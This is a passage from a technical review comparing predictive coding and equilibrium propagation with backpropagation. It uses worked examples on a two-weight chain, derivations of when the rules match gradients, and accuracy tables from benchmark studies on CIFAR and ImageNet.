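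On the two-weight chain, with x = w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the output clamped to the target of 0, the energy is ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)². The energy is lowest at h = ½, where both errors are −½. The update for w₁ is its error times its input, −½ × 1 = −½, and the update for w₂ is −½ × ½ = −¼. Backpropagation gives −1 for both. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of updates is 0.95, so the direction is nearly right, but the predictive coding updates are too small and unequal.

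The difference arises because predictive coding follows the gradient of the energy after settling. If r is the output error before clamping, this energy is ½r²/(1 + w₂²), which is the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w₂². The divisor is 2 here, which halves both updates. Raising w₂ also increases the divisor and so lowers the energy a little, which takes another ¼ off the update to w₂. In linear networks with many units, the divisor becomes a matrix. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) extends this result to networks with shortcut connections.

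### Conditions for equality with backpropagation

One way to match backpropagation is to weaken the feedback from the output. *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?* (Song, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes Whittington and Bogacz's 2017 result as an approximation of this kind. If the output's squared error has weight β in the energy, the chain settles at h = 1/(1 + β), and the updates, divided by β, are −1/(1 + β) and −1/(1 + β)². With β = 1 these are −½ and −¼ again. With β = 0.1 they are −0.91 and −0.83, and with β = 0.01 they are −0.99 and −0.98. As β approaches 0, both updates approach backpropagation's −1, which is called limiting equivalence.

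A small output error has a similar effect. With a target of 0.9 instead of 0, the chain's updates are −0.05 and −0.0475, compared with −0.1 and −0.1 for backpropagation. They point in almost the same direction but are about half as long. With several outputs, the direction can also be wrong, because the matrix divisor mixes the output errors.

Another route, the fixed prediction assumption, works for errors of any size. It holds every prediction and every slope at its value from the forward pass while the activities settle. In the chain, the output's prediction stays at 1, so its error stays at −1. The hidden unit settles where its own error equals w₂ × (−1) = −1, which puts h at 0. The update for w₁ is −1 × 1 = −1. The update for w₂ is the output error times the forward value of h, −1 × 1 = −1. (The settled value of h is 0 and would give w₂ no update at all, so the network has to remember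 the forward value too.)

The same argument covers any depth. Once settling has finished, step 3 no longer changes anything, so εₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀ(φ′(zₖ₊₁) ⊙ εₖ₊₁). Backpropagation uses this formula to carry errors down, with the sign reversed. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley used the assumption in *Predictive coding approximates backprop along arbitrary computation graphs* (2020) to extend the result beyond simple stacks of layers.

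Song and colleagues found a third route, which does not wait for the network to settle. It has these conditions:

- The activities start from a forward pass.
- The step size γ is exactly 1.
- The output weights change at step 0, the weights below them at step 1, and so on down the network.

In the chain, the output error at step 0 is −1 and h is still 1, so the update to w₂ is −1 × 1 = −1. The same step moves h from 1 to 0. At step 1 the hidden error is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the update to w₁ is −1. Song and colleagues prove that every update exactly equals backpropagation's.

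Song and colleagues use a local signal to replace the central clock that the schedule seems to need. A unit's error is exactly zero until the disturbance from the output reaches it. In their tests, a trigger that fires when the error becomes nonzero after four steps at zero found the right moment every time. With only one step of history, it succeeded 93.4% of the time. If γ is below 1 and the other conditions hold, the result is backpropagation with a learning rate that is multiplied by γ at each layer further from the output, which matters a great deal in deep networks.

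### Backpropagation under another name

One objection to these proofs is that they work by turning predictive coding into backpropagation. Rosenbaum raises it against the assumption of fixed predictions in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021). The assumption does not follow from the usual derivation of predictive coding, which treats the network as a statistical model of its inputs. Any neural circuit that could hold the predictions fixed could also implement backpropagation directly. Rosenbaum therefore doubts that this version is any more biologically plausible than backpropagation.

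The objection also applies to the timed schedule, because a disturbance that moves down one layer per step and updates each layer's weights when it arrives is a backward pass. The local trigger is an addition, since a layer needs no signal from outside the network to start its update. But the lower layers still update only after the upper ones, and the feedback still uses the forward weights.

These methods also do not save time. Zahid, Guo and Fountas pointed out in 2023 that signals between neighbours advance only one layer per step, so a network of depth L needs at least L steps in sequence, however many processors it has. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues make the same argument in *ePC* (2025) and call the often advertised advantage in parallelism "fundamentally flawed". In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues timed predictive coding and backpropagation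 over one pass through the training data on the same graphics processor. Predictive coding took 1.94 seconds against 1.82 for backpropagation on a small fully connected network, and 54.6 seconds against 7.6 on a seven-layer convolutional network with Tiny ImageNet images. Analogue hardware that settles by itself could change this comparison, but Goemaere and colleagues note that no such hardware exists yet for predictive coding.

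Another response is that learning rules should not aim to match backpropagation. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues argue that letting activities settle before weights change reduces interference between competing training signals. They report benefits when a network learns from one example at a time or learns tasks in sequence. If they are right, the difference between (−½, −¼) and (−1, −1) is worth keeping.

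Goemaere and colleagues sympathise with this view, but their own results on standard image tasks give it little support. When they searched for the most accurate settings, they consistently found ones close to backpropagation, which suggests that, at least for image classification, predictive coding works best when it stays close to backpropagation. They also leave open whether the reported benefits would persist in deeper networks, or whether they came from signals failing to reach the lower layers.

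### Why accuracy fell with depth

Papers on predictive coding long used different tasks and architectures, which made their results hard to compare. Pinchetti and colleagues released a software library, PCX, and a common set of tests. Their networks included VGG-5, VGG-7 and VGG-9, which are plain stacks of mostly convolutional layers with the depth in the name, and ResNet-18. Incremental predictive coding changes the weights at every settling step instead of only at the end. Centred nudging pulls the output slightly towards the target in some training epochs and pushes it slightly away in others. The CIFAR-10 accuracies were:

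| Method | VGG-5 | VGG-7 | VGG-9 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (squared error) | 89.43% | 89.91% | 90.02% | 93.21% |
| Predictive coding, centred nudging | 89.47% | 88.40% | 87.19% | 55.29% |
| Predictive coding, standard (cross-entropy) | 86.61% | 84.62% | 78.12% | 43.19% |
| Incremental predictive coding | 85.51% | 80.15% | 79.02% | 70.44% |

Backpropagation improves with depth, while every form of predictive coding gets worse. Incremental predictive coding is the best of them on ResNet-18, but it is 22.8 points behind backpropagation. The nudged version beats incremental predictive coding on all three VGG networks. The gap with backpropagation is wider on Tiny ImageNet, where ResNet-18 reached 58% accuracy with backpropagation and no more than 16% with any predictive coding method.

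The step size γ explains much of this. After a forward pass, the only error is at the output. Each settling step multiplies the error it passes down by γ, so the first signal to reach a layer n places below the output is scaled by γⁿ. Later steps add more signal, but slowly. In a simplified model by Goemaere and colleagues, where predictions stay fixed and layers pass errors on unchanged apart from the factor γ, the share of the output error that arrives after t steps is C(t, n)γⁿ(1 − γ)ᵗ⁻ⁿ, where C(t, n) is the number of ways to choose n steps out of t. With γ = 0.1, a layer ten places down has received about six millionths of the output error after 20 steps.

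Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes this worse because it rounds away any change smaller than about one part in a hundred million. A low layer can therefore stay unchanged for many steps and then change suddenly. In a 20-layer network, the signal took nearly 100 steps to reach the bottom layer. A researcher who stopped earlier could easily think the network had settled when its lowest layers had not begun to learn.

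Pinchetti and colleagues found that a step size of γ = 1 spread the energy evenly across a three-layer network, while γ = 0.01 left the first hidden layer with about a millionth of the last layer's energy. But accuracy was much worse with γ = 1, so larger steps are not a good solution.

Innocenti and colleagues identify a further difficulty, which is that settling is slow when the energy curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The number of settling steps grows with the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. For a linear chain with all its weights equal to 1, their formula gives a condition number of 3 with two hidden units, about 178 with 20, and about 6,700 with 128. In their experiments, the condition number also grew with width and rose during training.

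### Repairs for deep networks

Error-based predictive coding, the method of Goemaere and colleagues, removes the decay by adjusting the errors during settling instead of the activities, which it recomputes from hₖ = μₖ + εₖ in a forward pass. Each set of activities corresponds to exactly one set of errors, so the energy has the same minima and the weight updates at a minimum are the same. A change to any error now directly affects the output through all the layers above. One backward sweep through the network computes the gradients for all the errors, and the step size multiplies them only at the end. On a 20-layer linear network, where the exact solution is known, the method settled more than 100 times faster than the standard one.

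That backward sweep is the main calculation in backpropagation, so the method is no longer local, as Goemaere and colleagues acknowledge. They present it as a way to simulate predictive coding on digital computers, and prove that it reduces to backpropagation if it takes only one settling step or if the steps are tiny. In the chain, one step of size 0.1 moves the hidden error from 0 to −0.1, which is 0.1 times backpropagation's error.

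In tests on CIFAR-10, error-based predictive coding with a squared-error loss reached 92.17% accuracy with ResNet-18, against 92.36% for backpropagation. With VGG-9 it reached 88.80%, against 90.04% for backpropagation and 76.40% for standard predictive coding. The gap to backpropagation was larger on CIFAR-100 with VGG-7 and a cross-entropy loss, at 6.5 percentage points.

The μPC method of Innocenti and colleagues leaves the settling local and rescales the weights instead. In a residual network, where each layer adds its result to its input, the method multiplies each hidden layer's weights by 1/√(NL) and the output weights by 1/N, where N is the width and L the depth. This keeps activities at a stable size at any depth and brings predictive coding closer to backpropagation. The squared weights into each output unit sum to about N × 1/N² = 1/N, and each layer adds roughly one term of that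 size to the divisor from earlier. The divisor is then about 1 + L/N, which tends to 1 when the network is much wider than it is deep. Innocenti and colleagues prove this limit for linear residual networks.

Fully connected residual networks of up to 128 layers, trained with this scaling, reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in five epochs and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in under 15, with learning rates tuned on a network of only eight layers. The theorem does not explain these results. At the start of training, the equality held when the width was about 32 times the depth, but the deepest networks were only four times as wide as deep, and in large networks the settled energy drifted away from the loss as training went on. The condition number was no better either. The experiments show that a local rule can train a very deep network without collapsing, but they are weak evidence about accuracy,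 since much shallower networks do as well on both datasets.

Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, kept convolutional networks and made three changes:

- Spiking precision multiplies a layer's error by 1/γ at the moment the signal from the output first reaches it, which cancels the shrinkage.
- Forward updates compute the weight changes from the predictions of the original forward pass, not the settled ones.
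- BatchNorm freezing concerns batch normalisation, which rescales activities using statistics of the current batch of images. The method stops the stored statistics from changing during settling.

On CIFAR-10 with a ten-layer VGG network, standard predictive coding scored 72.75% and backpropagation 92.21%. Spiking precision alone reached 78.09% and forward updates alone 87.33%, but together they reached 92.07%. Each partly restores a condition under which predictive coding equals backpropagation. Spiking precision makes the first wave travel as if γ were 1, as in the timed schedule, and forward updates use half of the fixed prediction assumption. In the chain, forward updates leave the change to w₁ at −½ but restore the change to w₂ from −¼ to −1. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that storing the first predictions makes their method somewhat less biologically plausible.

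With BatchNorm freezing, the combination also performed about as well as backpropagation on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the ten-layer network scored 72.02%, against 71.25% for backpropagation with ordinary batch normalisation. On Tiny ImageNet, a 15-layer network scored 53.04%, against 53.21%. Without batch normalisation, the combination trailed by 6.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 points on Tiny ImageNet.

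Casnici and colleagues use learned direct feedback to make a first change to every layer's weights before settling begins. Each layer's activity then differs from its new prediction, so every layer has an error from the first settling step, without the usual delay. One settling step was enough to match or beat standard predictive coding, and training time fell by more than 60% on VGG-7 and VGG-9.

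### Computing the Jacobian transpose from local signals

Error-based predictive coding still needs a global backward sweep to multiply errors by each layer's Jacobian transpose. Shen and Li (2026), in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks*, replace the sweep with a formula whose factors are available at each layer. They consider layers that apply a linear operation L (such as a convolution), then a normalisation, then an activation function σ. If the normalisation statistics stay frozen while errors travel, then for any error v at the layer's output

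Jᵀv = Lᵀ(s ⊙ σ′ ⊙ v),

where s is the normalisation's gain for each channel and σ′ is the slope of the activation function.

The proof uses the chain rule. Frozen normalisation multiplies each channel by the gain s and adds a constant, so its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with s along the diagonal. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so its Jacobian is also diagonal, with the slopes as entries. The Jacobian of the whole layer is the product of these two and L, and transposing a product reverses the order of its factors. For example, if a connection has weight 3, the gain is ½ and the slope is 0.8, the connection passes down 3 × ½ × 0.8 = 1.2 times the error, whereas the weight alone would pass down 3 times the error.

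Without normalisation, s = 1 and this is the textbook formula for backpropagation, as Shen and Li say. Their contribution is to observe that each factor is available locally. But they go too far in concluding that weight feedback failed in the past because σ′ and the gain were missing. The usual form of feedback alignment already includes the slope, and Akrout and colleagues passed a normalisation scale to the feedback path in 2019. The larger problem in deep convolutional networks was the random matrix used in place of Lᵀ.

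Their algorithm, WF-Act-PC, adjusts errors as Goemaere and colleagues do, in 20 sweeps from the top of the network to the bottom. During the sweeps, the activities and slopes keep their values from the forward pass, so each error settles at the Jacobian transpose times the error above it. This is the fixed prediction condition again. With plain steps of size 1, a single sweep would give backpropagation's errors. Rosenbaum's objection applies in full, and one should expect near-parity in accuracy.

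Shen and Li state three exceptions to locality and test the effect of each with ablations on VGG-5 trained on CIFAR-10. The full method scored 88.25% in these tests.

- **Weight symmetry.** The feedback uses Lᵀ, the exact transpose of the forward weights. Replacing it with a random matrix cut accuracy to 27.42%.
- **Spectral-norm control.** After each update, the algorithm trims any layer that amplifies some input pattern more than threefold. To find that pattern it multiplies repeatedly by the whole weight matrix, which no single synapse could do. Switching the control off cost 0.85 points.
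- **Max pooling.** These layers keep only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The exact transpose sends the error back to the position that held it. Shen and Li avoid storing that position by copying the error to all four. The exact version scored about 1.25 points higher.

The first exception, weight transport, matters far more than the others. Shen and Li leave combining their formula with learned feedback to future work.

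Other ablations removed single factors from the formula, and leaving out σ′ cut accuracy to 81.62%. The main networks have no normalisation, so Shen and Li tested the gain s separately by adding batch normalisation to VGG-5, where leaving out s lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Replacing the local formula with automatic differentiation, the software that performs the usual backward sweep, raised the original network's accuracy to 89.01%. That difference of 0.8 points is more than twice the spread between runs of either method, although Shen and Li call it "within seed variance". It probably comes from the pooling approximation. Locality itself therefore adds no accuracy, which weakens their claim that the method improves with depth because its transport is local.

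Shen and Li trained a backpropagation baseline with the same data augmentation and searched for its best learning rate on each network, except for VGG-5 on CIFAR-10. The table gives results after 50 epochs. The CIFAR-100 figures for VGG-7 and VGG-9 come from a supplementary run in which they also tuned their own method's learning rate in the same way.

| Dataset | Method | VGG-5 | VGG-7 | VGG-9 | ResNet-18 |
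|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WF-Act-PC | 88.25% | 92.15% | 93.57% | 92.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tuned backpropagation | 88.03% | 91.39% | 92.43% | 91.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | WF-Act-PC | 65.64% | 68.76% | 71.06% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tuned backpropagation | 64.09% | 69.00% | 71.90% | 70.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WF-Act-PC | 46.0% | – | – | 61.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Tuned backpropagation | 45.0% | – | – | 59.2% |

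The method beats the tuned baseline by 0.8 to 1.2 points on the three deeper CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.24 points behind on VGG-7, a tie, and 0.84 points behind on VGG-9, a small but statistically significant gap. With the settings of the main experiments, the VGG-9 gap was 1.58 points. The Tiny ImageNet scores for WF-Act-PC come from a single run per network.

The table omits some results that beat WF-Act-PC. With ResNet-18, the backpropagation runs of Pinchetti and colleagues beat it on both CIFAR datasets, reaching 93.21% on CIFAR-10 and 72.32% on CIFAR-100, which raises the question of how strong the tuned baseline was. With VGG-5 on CIFAR-10, their squared-error run (89.43%) and their centred-nudging version of predictive coding (89.47%) also beat it.

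Because the settled errors match those of backpropagation, something else must explain predictive coding's wins. Shen and Li suggest that the repeated sweeps act as a regulariser, which discourages a network from memorising its training images, but they call this a hypothesis. Spectral-norm control and their limit on the size of the output error could also explain the wins, and they did not report a backpropagation run with both. The sweeps also slow training. An epoch took 22 seconds on VGG-5, against 7 for backpropagation, and 57 seconds on ResNet-18, against 13. Using a single sweep cut the VGG-5 time to 6.4 seconds, and the network still reached 87.64% accuracy.

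In Qi and colleagues' results, the accuracy of spiking precision with forward updates rose from 89.45% on VGG-5 to 92.07% on VGG-10, which contradicts Shen and Li's claim that theirs is the only predictive coding method whose accuracy improves with depth. Several methods now remedy the collapse in accuracy with depth seen in the PCX benchmark. Those that come closest to backpropagation's accuracy on convolutional networks all bring back part of its calculation.

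## Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, like predictive coding, gets its error signal by letting a network settle. It pulls the output slightly towards the target, instead of fixing it there, and measures how far the settled activities shift. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, proved that this shift gives the exact gradient of the loss as the pull shrinks to zero. Their proof covers any network whose activities settle to a minimum of an energy function, including predictive coding networks. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used the method to bring a predictive coding network close to backpropagation's accuracy on full-size ImageNet.

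### Free and nudged equilibria

An energy-based network has a function E that assigns a number to every possible set of activities, given the input and the weights. The activities move downhill on E until they reach a minimum, the free equilibrium, and the output units' values there are the prediction. Scellier and Bengio used a Hopfield network, in which every connection carries signals both ways with the same weight. Leaving out the bias terms, its energy is

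E = ½ Σᵢ sᵢ² − Σᵢ<ⱼ Wᵢⱼ ρ(sᵢ)ρ(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the activity of unit i, ρ(sᵢ) is its firing rate, and the second sum counts each pair of connected units once. Two active units joined by a positive weight lower the energy, and the squared terms stop the activities from growing without limit.

To learn from an example, the network settles a second time with a small multiple β of the cost C added to its energy, so that the total is F = E + βC. For a squared error, the extra term acts like a weak spring between each output unit and its target. The outputs move a little, the disturbance spreads down through the same two-way connections, and the network comes to rest at the nudged equilibrium. Each weight then changes in proportion to

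(1/β) × [ρ(sᵢ)ρ(sⱼ) at the nudged equilibrium − ρ(sᵢ)ρ(sⱼ) at the free equilibrium].

The weight update is Hebbian in the second phase and anti-Hebbian in the first. Each synapse needs the activity of only the two neurons it connects, but it also needs information about which phase the network is in.

### Why the shift gives the gradient

Let θ be the weights, s(β) the equilibrium at nudging strength β, and G the total energy F at that equilibrium. Changing β slightly changes G directly, through the term βC in F, and indirectly, by moving the equilibrium. The indirect part is zero because the derivative of F with respect to the activities is zero at an equilibrium. So the derivative of G with respect to β is the cost C at s(β). For the same reason, the derivative of G with respect to θ is ∂F/∂θ at s(β), with the activities held fixed.

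The order in which one differentiates a smooth function does not matter. Differentiating the first result by θ must therefore give the same answer as differentiating the second by β:

dC(s(β))/dθ = d/dβ [∂F/∂θ at s(β)].

At β = 0, the left side is the gradient of the loss on the network's free prediction. The right side is the rate at which the energy's gradient with respect to the parameters changes as the nudge begins, which can be estimated from two settled states. In the Hopfield network, ∂F/∂Wᵢⱼ is −ρ(sᵢ)ρ(sⱼ), so gradient descent on the loss gives the local rule above.

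The theorem needs an energy that is twice differentiable and an equilibrium that moves smoothly as β and θ change. Montanari and colleagues require a nondegenerate stable equilibrium, meaning the energy curves upwards in every direction around it. The network must also reach equilibrium, and the cost must depend on where it settles. *PotentialEP* (2026), which trains image-generating models, notes this restriction on the cost. GradEP avoids it for costs that involve the energy's gradient by building a second energy whose equilibrium position encodes that gradient.

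The theorem gives the gradient for a settling Hopfield network, not an ordinary feedforward one, because the free equilibrium depends on feedback connections as well as forward ones. Equilibrium propagation should therefore be compared with backpropagation through time, which treats each settling step as a layer and passes errors back through all of them. Ernoult and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for tiny β, the two methods agree step by step as the nudged phase unfolds. With the predictive coding energy, the free equilibrium is the forward pass, so the gradient as β approaches zero is that of ordinary backpropagation.

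### The two-weight chain

For the chain with x = w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a target of 0, let o be the output unit. The total energy is

F = ½(h − 1)² + ½(o − h)² + ½βo².

Setting its slopes in h and o to zero gives h = (1 + β)/(1 + 2β) and o = 1/(1 + 2β). The energy's gradient for w₁ is 1 − h, which equals β/(1 + 2β). It is zero at the free equilibrium, so dividing by β gives the estimate

1/(1 + 2β).

The true gradient is 1. With β = 0.1 the estimate is 0.833, and with β = 0.01 it is 0.980. The estimate for w₂ is (1 + β)/(1 + 2β)², or 0.764 at β = 0.1. (Weakening the output's error in predictive coding gave 1/(1 + β) for w₁. Here the output unit can move too, which adds a second β.)

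A negative β pushes the output away from the target. With β = −0.1 the estimate for w₁ is 1.25, too large where the positive nudge gave too small a value. Averaging the two cancels most of the error and gives

1/(1 − 4β²),

which is 1.042 at β = 0.1. Halving β roughly halves the error of a one-sided estimate but cuts the error of this centred one to about a quarter.

The chain also shows where the theorem's conditions fail. At β = −½ the one-sided formula divides by zero, because the push away from the target is as strong as the pull toward the network's prediction. For β below −½, there is no stable equilibrium and the output grows without bound.

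### The sign of the nudge

Kerjan and colleagues distinguish four schemes:

- **Forward** compares a nudge towards the target with the free equilibrium.
- **Backward** compares a nudge away from the target with the free equilibrium.
- **Centred** compares nudges in both directions with each other.
- **Random** uses a one-sided nudge and picks its sign by chance for each training example.

The forward and backward schemes have errors of similar size when β is small, yet their results differ enormously. Scellier, Ernoult and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Energy-Based Learning Algorithms for Analog Computing*, where they prove that equilibrium propagation at any β follows the exact gradient of a substitute for the loss. This substitute is a lower bound on the true loss when β is positive and an upper bound when β is negative.

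In the chain, the substitute for the loss is ½r²/(1 + β(1 + w₂²)), where r is the output error. When β is positive, training can lower the substitute by raising w₂ without reducing the error. When β is negative, the substitute is an upper bound on the loss, so lowering it forces the loss down too. The centred scheme's substitute differs from the loss only by an amount proportional to β².

Scellier and colleagues trained a convolutional Hopfield network with five layers of weights using the forward, backward and centred schemes, with the same settings throughout. They also tested weak clamping, which fixes the output part of the way towards the target instead of pulling on it. Converted from their error rates, the test accuracies were:

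| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 98.3% | 16.1% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| Backward | 99.6% | 19.6% | 88.1% | 55.3% |
| Centred | 99.6% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| Centred, weak clamping | 99.6% | 95.8% | 85.1% | 53.5% |
| Backpropagation through time (truncated) | 99.6% | 96.2% | 89.9% | 66.6% |

The choice of scheme barely matters on MNIST but changes accuracy by tens of percentage points on CIFAR-100, where even the best scheme is 3.6 points behind backpropagation. The backward scheme collapsed on SVHN with one weight initialisation but did much better with another.

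In the chain, weak clamping does not recover backpropagation's gradient even as β shrinks. If the output is fixed at 1 − β, the hidden unit settles halfway, at 1 − β/2, and the estimate for w₁ is ½ however small β is. In general, this estimate is backpropagation's gradient divided by 1 + w₂², the same divisor that appears in standard predictive coding, which is full clamping (β = 1). Clamping also leaves no choice of cost function. Kerjan and colleagues class the "centred nudging" of Pinchetti and colleagues as weak clamping with a random sign.

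### Exact gradients from a finite nudge

A tiny β makes the gradient estimate accurate but the signal small, which is a problem for noisy hardware. Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations*, remove the need for a tiny β by letting it take complex values. They move β slowly around a circle centred on zero and let the network settle at each point. The gradient is given by the first Fourier coefficient of ∂F/∂θ, the part that oscillates once per cycle of β. Distortions from the finite size of the nudge oscillate at higher frequencies, so they average out.

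In practice one samples N points on the circle, and two points, β and −β, give the centred scheme. In the chain, an even number of points gives the estimate 1/(1 − (2β)ᴺ) for w₁. At β = 0.1, using four points instead of two reduces the error from 0.042 to 0.0016. At β = 0.4, the estimate is 2.78 with two points and 1.01 with twenty, so a strong nudge needs many more points. The circle must also stay inside the region where stable equilibria exist, which in the chain means a radius below ½. Laborieux and Zenke saw the method break down in the same way in a small network when the circle was too large.

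Holomorphic equilibrium propagation helps networks learn despite noise. On MNIST, with noise added to every unit, the ordinary one-sided scheme reached 11.3% accuracy with β = 0.1 and 97.0% with β = 0.4. The holomorphic version reached 98.0% with β = 0.4, the same accuracy as without noise.

The theorem requires functions that are differentiable in the complex sense, which rules out the usual rectified units and max pooling, so Laborieux and Zenke used smooth substitutes. Their five-layer network scored 61.6% on CIFAR-100 and 36.5% on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels. The backpropagation baseline scored 62.0% and 37.2%. It was a feedforward network with rectified units, because the smooth units trained poorly under backpropagation. The equilibrium propagation runs used only two points, so they test the centred estimate in a smooth network more than the exactness theorem.

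### From MNIST to deeper networks

Scellier and Bengio's own experiments used only MNIST, where networks with one to three hidden layers had test errors between 2% and 3%. They set β = 1, which is not a small nudge. They also needed a different learning rate for each layer and could not fully explain why.

*Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2021) introduced the centred scheme and applied equilibrium propagation to CIFAR-10. With a squared-error loss, its convolutional network reached 13.4% accuracy with the forward scheme and 87.6% with the centred one, against 88.9% for backpropagation through time. Random signs averaged 78.5% because one of the five runs failed; the other four averaged 87.4%. By 2023, Scellier and colleagues had reached 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.4% on CIFAR-100 with the centred scheme, using better settings and longer training.

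Deeper networks were harder to train. Lin, Bal and Sengupta (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs*, found that in a 13-layer network the input signal faded as it moved up the layers and the nudge faded as it moved down, so the middle layers had almost no difference between equilibria to learn from. They added error signals at intermediate layers, taken either from the labels or from a network that had already learned the task. Networks of 7 to 13 layers then trained successfully, with best scores of 89.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.8% on CIFAR-100. Both scores are below what Scellier and colleagues' five-layer network had reached two years earlier, although Lin and colleagues call them state of the art.

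*Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025) used shortcut connections instead. A Hopfield network with more than five convolutional layers in a row barely improved during training without them, but a network with shortcuts and 13 sets of weights reached 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its feedforward equivalent reached 93.78% with backpropagation.

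On CIFAR-100 the same network scored 71.05% with equilibrium propagation and 75.12% with backpropagation. Moving from five layers to 13 added 2.6 points for backpropagation but only 0.3 for equilibrium propagation. Parity on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method uses depth.

### Predictive coding networks on ImageNet

The Hopfield results all depend on both how well equilibrium propagation estimates a gradient and how well a Hopfield network classifies images. Kerjan and colleagues separate these two effects by using the predictive coding energy. Their network is an ordinary feedforward network at test time, so backpropagation on the same architecture is a direct baseline. The free phase is a single forward pass. Because the energy gradient is zero at the free equilibrium, the forward, backward and random schemes need only one nudged equilibrium, while the centred scheme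 needs two.

To find a nudged equilibrium, they repeatedly set each hidden layer to the prediction from the layer below plus the error from the layer above, multiplied by the Jacobian transpose. They update the even-numbered layers first and then the odd ones, so the signal travels two layers per round. This order worked far better than updating all layers together. It also let them use a step size of 1, which had hurt accuracy in Pinchetti and colleagues' experiments.

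They first tuned the settings that the two algorithms share, including the initial weights, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and cost function. They then tuned the settings specific to equilibrium propagation, such as the scheme, β and the number of rounds. The theorem justifies this order, since the two gradients agree as β goes to zero. Sharing settings also makes backpropagation a properly matched baseline, although separate tuning might have suited either algorithm better.

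The first comparison used VGG5, a five-layer network, with the centred scheme, β = 0.02 and five rounds of settling. Converted from error rates and averaged over three runs, the top-1 accuracies were:

| Cost function | Algorithm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Equilibrium propagation | 99.68% | 92.2% | 69.9% | 29.2% |
| Squared error | Backpropagation | 99.67% | 92.0% | 69.9% | 29.3% |
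| Cross-entropy | Equilibrium propagation | 99.55% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 40.0% |
| Cross-entropy | Backpropagation | 99.52% | 90.5% | 65.8% | 40.2% |

The two algorithms' results never differ by more than half a point. Changing the cost function, along with its learning rate and sometimes its batch size, shifted results by more than 4 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 11 on the small ImageNet images. If these settings had differed between the algorithms, the comparison could easily have made one look better.

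On CIFAR-100, accuracy barely changed as β varied from 0.0002 to 0.1, provided settling ran for at least four rounds. All the schemes and both kinds of perturbation did about equally well there. On the small ImageNet images, nudging with cross-entropy clearly beat clamping, except under the forward scheme. The centred scheme was best, but the random and backward schemes came close, which they had not done in the earlier Hopfield experiments.

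Kerjan and colleagues trained VGG10, a ten-layer network, on full-size ImageNet (224×224 images) for 50 epochs, with β = 0.05 and ten rounds of settling. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 error | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 67.65% | 12.20% | 36 hours |
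| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 66.19% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random | 65.27% | 14.02% | 10 days |

This was the first demonstration of either equilibrium propagation or predictive coding at this scale. The 1.5-point gap in top-1 accuracy is small but probably real, since a version with shortcut connections trailed its own baseline by the same amount.

The gap may come from the settling. Kerjan and colleagues found that the total energy of VGG10 often ended higher than it began, so the settled state was not the global minimum and could have been a saddle point. They point out that the gradient formula requires only a stationary point. But along the path of stable minima that starts at the forward pass, the energy cannot end above where it started. When it did end higher, the network had either left the theorem's path or not finished settling.

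Kerjan and colleagues conclude that equilibrium propagation may be hard to scale in other physical systems more because of those systems than because of the learning rule. The VGG5 results and the 4-point CIFAR-100 gap in Hopfield networks support this. However, predictive coding networks also avoid one of the hardest parts of the problem, because their free phase needs no settling.

### Settling time, symmetric weights and hardware

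Settling is slow on a GPU. In Scellier and Bengio's networks, the free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. E P and Srinivasan used 120 free steps and 50 for each nudge, and their largest network took over 30 hours to train on CIFAR-10. On full-size ImageNet, the centred scheme took 12 times as long as backpropagation, although Kerjan and colleagues expect that compiling their code would speed it up.

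Equilibrium propagation uses less memory than backpropagation through time, which must store every settling step. Lin and colleagues measured an 18-fold saving on their deepest networks. It saves no memory compared with ordinary backpropagation in a feedforward network. E P and Srinivasan's Hopfield network used 1,612 MiB, while its feedforward counterpart used 1,324 MiB.

Equilibrium propagation also still has the weight transport problem. A Hopfield connection uses the same weight in both directions, and the Jacobian transpose in Kerjan and colleagues' settling rule contains the forward weights. Laborieux and colleagues tried separate feedback weights on CIFAR-10. With an older learning rule, the two sets of weights did not align well and accuracy fell to 24.5%. A Kolen-Pollack rule, which gives both sets the same updates and decay, raised accuracy to 86.9%, 1.5 points below the network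 with shared weights. Nobody has yet shown a similar recovery on ImageNet with equilibrium propagation.

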